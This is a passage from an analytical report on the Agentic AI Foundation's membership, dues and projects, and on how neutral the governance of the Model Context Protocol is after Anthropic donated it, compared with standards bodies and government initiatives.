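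| Platinum | $350,000 | $370,000 | A guaranteed board seat for each of eight members |
| Gold | $200,000 | $220,000 | One shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | $10,000 to $95,000 | May nominate people for committees |
| Associate | Free | Free | No vote or board seat |

Silver dues depend on how many people the whole corporate group employs, with the lowest rate for fewer than 100 employees and the highest for 5,000 or more. Every paying member must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which probably explains the surcharge for newcomers. Only non-profit, academic and government bodies can become associates, and the AAIF has to approve them.

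The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page listed the same prices in April 2026, and they were still current in October. The price list doesn't give a billing period. The dues are probably annual, because the Linux Foundation's *P4 fund charter* (2024), for a fund that supports a networking language, refers to an "annual fee".

The AAIF announced a total of 50 Gold members up to October 2026. If all of them stayed and paid the lower list price, together they would contribute $10 million, compared with $2.8 million from the eight Platinum members.

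### Growth in members

| Date | Total members | Gold added | Silver added | Associates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | 49 | 18 | 23 | 0 |
| 24 February 2026 | 146 | 18 | 79 | 0 |
| 18 May 2026 | 190 | 4 | 27 | 12 |
| 12 August 2026 | 247 | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| 22 October 2026 | 305 | 7 | 33 | 18 |

The first total also includes the eight Platinum members. Axios reported that the AAIF started with fewer than 40 members, but the launch announcement lists 49 organisations, and adding the 97 that joined in February gives exactly 146. The October figures are also inconsistent. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 60 new members, but its breakdown adds up to 58, which is the number that fits the total of 305.

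Most of the early members sold software or computing infrastructure. JPMorgan Chase and American Express joined as Gold members in February, which the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced along with Nalley's appointment. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds 43 members to reach 190* that the payments company Stripe joined as a Gold member in May, and that the US Army and two US national laboratories became associates. Visa, Wells Fargo and Alibaba joined in August, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and the Gates Foundation in October.

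Total membership is a poor measure of how many organisations help fund or run the AAIF. About one in six members are associates, which pay nothing and cannot vote, and nearly two-thirds are Silver members.

### agentgateway, Agent2Agent and later projects

The AAIF had three projects at its launch and ten by October 2026. One of the first additions was agentgateway, software that sits between agents and the systems they run on. It routes their traffic, enforces an organisation's policies and lets operators monitor activity. It joined between 18 May 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) did not list it among its projects, and 12 August, when it did. The August announcement wrongly calls it a founding project.

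Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Google had launched A2A in April 2025 and then donated it to the Linux Foundation's wider collection of projects, so the August move was within the Linux Foundation.

With A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and delegate a task to the agent that published it, even if different companies built the two agents with different software. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a restaurant urgently needs ingredients. Its agent checks the inventory system through MCP, then uses A2A to get prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents. Two other protocols handle the checkout and prove that someone authorised the purchase.

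Four more projects joined on 22 October 2026, when the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) also listed one called Agent Router among its existing projects:

- Agent Skills, from Anthropic, is a format for packaging instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can load when it needs them.
- Open Responses, from OpenAI, is a specification that lets developers write a request once and send it to models from different companies.
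- OpenEnv, from Hugging Face, is a framework for building environments in which agents learn by trial and error. It uses MCP as the agents' interface.
- OpenSandbox, from Alibaba, runs agents and the code they write in isolation from other systems.

Agent Skills was Anthropic's second donation to the AAIF. Soria Parra spoke for the company in the announcement while chairing the committee that reviews new projects.

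## Why Anthropic staff said neutral governance mattered, and how neutral the result is

Anthropic's staff argued that other companies could not safely rely on MCP while a competitor owned it. The donation solved most of that problem, but Anthropic employees kept the final veto over the specification.

### The staff's case

David Soria Parra made most of the argument in public, in interviews after the donation. It has four premises:

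- A protocol works only if anyone may implement it. Soria Parra told OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, in 2026 that the alternative was a proprietary interface under one company's control.
- A true standard has to be free of trademark and licence risk. He said in the same interview that the team decided early on either to create a foundation or to donate MCP to one.
- Developers have to trust that the protocol will stay open. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer at the time, said in the Agentic AI Foundation launch announcement of 9 December 2025 that the donation ensured MCP "stays open, neutral, and community-driven".
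- AI companies should compete on their models and not on who controls the connections. Soria Parra told OpenUK this too. On a panel in December 2025, which WorkOS's *The Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) summarises, he compared MCP to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, as a common layer that makes the whole industry better off.

Only two of these premises, trademark risk and trust, support donating MCP to a foundation. Free implementation requires an open licence, which MCP had from the start, and companies can compete on models while sharing a layer that one of them owns.

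Soria Parra explained the trademark risk in *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP*, a Stack Overflow podcast from March 2026. Before the donation, engineers from several companies shared the decisions, but Anthropic still owned the trademarks and logos. He said that companies in the same position had later closed off parts of other open-source projects, though he declined to name them. After the donation, he said, Anthropic could no longer sue people over MCP. He said it never would have, but other companies could not know that. This is the strongest part of the staff's case, because a competitor has little reason to rely on Anthropic's promise not to sue while Anthropic still has the power to do so.

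Anthropic does not apply this argument to Claude, its main product. Soria Parra told OpenUK that Anthropic supports open-source software "when it makes sense" and believes proprietary models are the safest for widespread enterprise development, but he did not explain why. The two positions are compatible, since a protocol needs unrelated developers to build both clients and servers, and a model does not. They also suit Anthropic's business, because it sells Claude rather than MCP, and each new MCP server makes Claude more useful.

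### Adoption came before neutrality

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all committed to MCP by May 2025. The project had no formal governance until 31 July and no foundation until December, so these companies did not need neutral governance to adopt it.

Soria Parra told OpenUK that adoption was "simply rational" because every AI company had the same integration problem. He added that open, merit-based governance and transparent decisions let other companies build trust in MCP "before fully committing".

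That reply is hard to reconcile with his own governance proposal of July 2025, in which he complained that contributors could not see how the project made decisions. Competitors' engineers did have direct access to the people in charge. Nick Cooper of OpenAI told GitHub, "I don't meet with Anthropic, I meet with David." Such working relationships could build trust among the engineers involved, but they gave less assurance to a company that had no one in those meetings.

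Neutrality could still have mattered for lasting commitment. A company can easily add MCP support to a product and remove it later, but rebuilding its internal systems around the protocol is a much bigger risk. According to GitHub's history of MCP, openness drove the first adoption, and neutral governance became "unavoidable" once many companies depended on the protocol. In the launch announcement, Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS said a vendor-neutral foundation let developers "invest confidently". Shawn Edwards, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, expected MCP's new home to help it spread in finance. Both companies were joining the foundation that day, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would have done without it.

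The largest companies' earlier behaviour suggests that they would have committed anyway. A Microsoft engineer was rewriting MCP's authorisation rules in April 2025. By November, OpenAI had built on MCP to create its Apps SDK, the toolkit for making applications that run inside ChatGPT. Google extended MCP to its own services the day after the donation, so it must have started that work while Anthropic still owned the protocol.

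These companies may, however, have expected the donation. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Block approached it about a neutral home for goose after releasing the agent in January 2025, and that Anthropic wanted the same for MCP. The two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two, and OpenAI then joined. But according to the Latent Space podcast, the three companies did not know at first that the others were talking to the Linux Foundation, so OpenAI was probably not counting on a donation when it adopted MCP in March.

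Growth since the donation does not show whether neutral ownership mattered either. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly SDK downloads had quadrupled that year, but they had also grown very quickly the year before. Neutral ownership probably mattered less to the big AI companies than to businesses such as banks, which have to plan years ahead and have less influence over the protocol.

### MCP Apps

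MCP Apps is a useful test of what the foundation added, because OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together. It addresses a limitation of ordinary MCP tools, which return text or structured data. If a user asks for sales figures and the tool returns several hundred rows, the model can summarise them, but the user has to write another prompt to sort them or see only last week's.

With the extension, a server can supply a small web page to go with a tool. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how this works:

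1. The tool's description includes the address of the page, so the application can fetch and inspect it.
2. The application displays the page inside the conversation, in a sandbox, which is a sealed-off frame with restricted permissions.
3. The user sorts or filters the data by clicking. The page can call the server's tools through the application, which can ask for the user's approval first.
4. The page can report the user's choices to the model, which takes them into account in its next answer.

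The dates contradict Nalley's claim that MCP's move to the foundation made this collaboration possible. Core Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic published the proposal with the creators of MCP-UI on 21 November 2025, 18 days before the donation. They had already built an early SDK, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). de Wet (2025) reported the joint proposal three days later in *Anthropic and OpenAI cosign UI app layer for MCP*.

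The proposal gives a practical reason for the collaboration. Developers were adding interfaces to MCP in incompatible ways, which made it harder for one server to work with several applications. That could hurt both OpenAI and Anthropic, whoever owned the protocol.

The foundation is more likely to have helped with what came afterwards. The maintainers refined the specification in the seven weeks between the donation and the launch. By April 2026, OpenAI had made MCP Apps the standard way for outside developers to build interactive features in ChatGPT, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026). OpenAI already had its own toolkit for this, so adopting a shared specification meant giving up some control over its best-known product. This is the clearest sign of lasting commitment from a competitor. It came after the donation, but that does not show that the donation caused it.

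Soria Parra has claimed less than Nalley. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) reports that he said at an April 2026 conference that "little has actually changed" in the project's governance. The benefit he named was more direct feedback from companies that use MCP. A later panel in Amsterdam that included him and Cooper, however, credited a neutral space where competitors can compare notes, according to the foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*.

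### Three senses of "neutral"

People who call MCP neutral may mean its legal ownership, the funding and board of its foundation, or the authority to decide what the specification says. Its ownership is quite neutral, its funding less so, and its technical authority the least.

LF Projects is MCP's legal home and sets the rules for using its name. The Linux Foundation told The Stack in December 2025 that it held the trademarks, but this was premature, because a trademark directory still listed Anthropic as the owner of the main US registration two months later. Once complete, the trademark transfer would matter most in a serious dispute. If Anthropic fell out with everyone else, it would need LF Projects' permission to use the name, like any other company, whereas before the donation it would have kept the name.

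**Funding and board seats.** Each of the AAIF's eight Platinum members pays the same dues for a guaranteed board seat, which puts them on equal terms with each other but not with everyone else. On 10 December 2025, Melvin Carvalho complained on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, that the AAIF looked like "a pay for access model". He quoted the $350,000 price of a board seat and asked whether there was room for a royalty-free effort alongside it. Cornejo (2025), in *Re*, replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation, another open-source body, also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. This shows that fees are normal but doesn't answer Carvalho's point about what the AAIF's fee buys.

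Nobody has to join the AAIF to work on MCP. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, told the December panel that developers could start contributing directly through GitHub or the project's chat channels. The AAIF's board has no vote on the specification, so paying dues does not buy a vote. MCP is already royalty-free.

But the people who do vote come from the same companies. Nalley's post identifies Paul Carleton, whose employer isn't listed on the project's own pages, as a member of Anthropic's technical staff. If he still works there, all eight Core Maintainers work for five Platinum members. They serve as individuals, chosen for demonstrated expertise, but gaining that expertise takes a lot of working time, which large companies can pay for. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that Anthropic still did a lot of the work on MCP and that he wanted the project to depend less on its resources.

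**Technical authority.** Anthropic employees hold both vetoes and, counting Carleton, four of the eight votes, so the other companies' engineers cannot outvote them. Soria Parra said on the podcast that engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft steer MCP together, rather than Anthropic alone. That fairly describes ordinary decisions, such as the removal of sessions, which Google and Microsoft engineers wanted for their own reasons. He also told the December panel that committee members usually disagreed with the people bringing a proposal, not with each other. He said they most often responded to a proposal by asking whether its author had built it and shown that it worked.

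The veto matters when cooperation breaks down. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, Lead Maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning publicly, and an obviously self-serving veto could drive away competitors whose products make MCP worth using. The risk of losing those companies restrains the Lead Maintainers, but only if the companies are willing to leave, because the rules give them no way to appeal.

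The project passed up a chance to share this veto between companies in April 2026, when Den Delimarsky became the second Lead Maintainer. Soria Parra wrote in the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that the governance model was meant to stop any one person becoming a bottleneck. Delimarsky was well qualified, but appointing someone from another company would also have prevented a bottleneck, and would have given the veto to two competitors.

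### Control through products

*How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, from Asimov's Addendum, argues that a company can also dominate an open standard without owning it or voting on it. Its example is Android. Android's core is open source, but phone makers that wanted Google Maps, YouTube or the Play Store had to preinstall all of Google's apps and make some of its services the default. Many other companies' apps relied on Google's services, so few phone makers could refuse. The EU ruled much of this illegal in 2018 and fined Google €4.34 billion.

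For MCP, the comparable risk is in the applications that connect to servers. OpenAI and Google both offer interfaces that run a developer's whole agent on their own computers. The provider's search tool can run beside the agent, while a request to an outside MCP server has to cross the internet. Developers might choose the built-in tools because they are faster, and then find it hard to change provider. Asimov's Addendum proposes letting developers run their MCP servers next to the agent in the provider's cloud, which would remove most of the delay.

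In a TechCrunch quote that the newsletter repeats, Zemlin responds to worries about dominance by arguing that dominance can come from "merit and not vendor control". He gives the example of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. That is possible, but it does not address the case of Android, whose dominance owed much to Google's contracts.

Companies can also keep useful features in their own products. Shortly before the donation, Anthropic added tool search, which finds relevant tools without loading every description, to its developer platform instead of to MCP. The maintainers' MCP roadmap of November 2026 includes a related feature that would let clients learn about a server's tools as they need them. MCP Apps had already turned ideas from an OpenAI product into a shared specification. The record so far is better than the comparison with Android suggests, but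 it depends on companies continuing to share voluntarily.

### Standards bodies and governments

The main alternative to a company-funded foundation is a formal standards body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's basic protocols and has no paid membership, so Carvalho's complaint about fees would not apply to it, though it would apply at least partly to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

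MCP already uses IETF standards for web traffic, data formats, authorisation and encryption, as Sarker (2026) notes in a draft submitted to the IETF in June. The MCP roadmap adds two more for agents, DPoP and token exchange. DPoP requires whoever presents an access token to prove that they hold a matching secret key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Token exchange could let an agent obtain a token with narrower permissions for a helper agent. The maintainers plan to coordinate this work with two IETF groups.

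People who want the IETF to do more mostly point to technical gaps, not to the AAIF's funding. Sarker argues that MCP and A2A lack a way to discover services across organisations and a verifiable record of who delegated authority to whom. Sarker also lists session continuity as missing, although MCP's maintainers removed sessions on purpose. *AI Protocols* (2025), an IETF draft from two months before the donation, adds that the existing protocols partly overlapped and that a company backed each one (Anthropic for MCP, Google for A2A and Cisco for the Agntcy framework). The AAIF now hosts both MCP and A2A, which partly addresses the concern about company control but does not fill the technical gaps.

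By July 2026, the IETF had not agreed on its role. At a meeting that month, participants voted 154 to 51 to create a working group on agent protocols, then rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38, Forkast reported. The chairs had said the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them, according to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*. Even a successful working group would therefore have left MCP's maintainers in charge of MCP.

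MCP's fifth release came out five days after that meeting. MCP's defenders see this speed as an advantage, along with the habit of testing ideas in working code before standardising them. Cooper told the December panel that nobody can specify a protocol completely in advance and that developers have to derive it from problems people already have. The IETF has also long valued working code, so the two differ mainly in pace.

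MCP's fast development has caused problems. The maintainers had to revise the first authorisation rules within three months, after an outside specialist criticised them. Soria Parra told the panel that he would now make "a very different choice" about remote connections and authentication. A slower review by more outside experts might have caught the authorisation problem before release, but it would also have delayed remote servers when companies were already building them.

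Government is another possible source of neutrality. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST wants industry to lead on standards and open-source communities to develop the protocols, so the initiative does not compete with MCP. NIST's own role includes supporting research on agents' security and identity, holding technical meetings, and looking for gaps.

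NIST sells no AI products, so it can be more neutral between companies than a board of vendors. But it is less neutral between countries, since one goal of its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier." The AAIF's members include the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba, which would have little reason to see a body with that goal as neutral.
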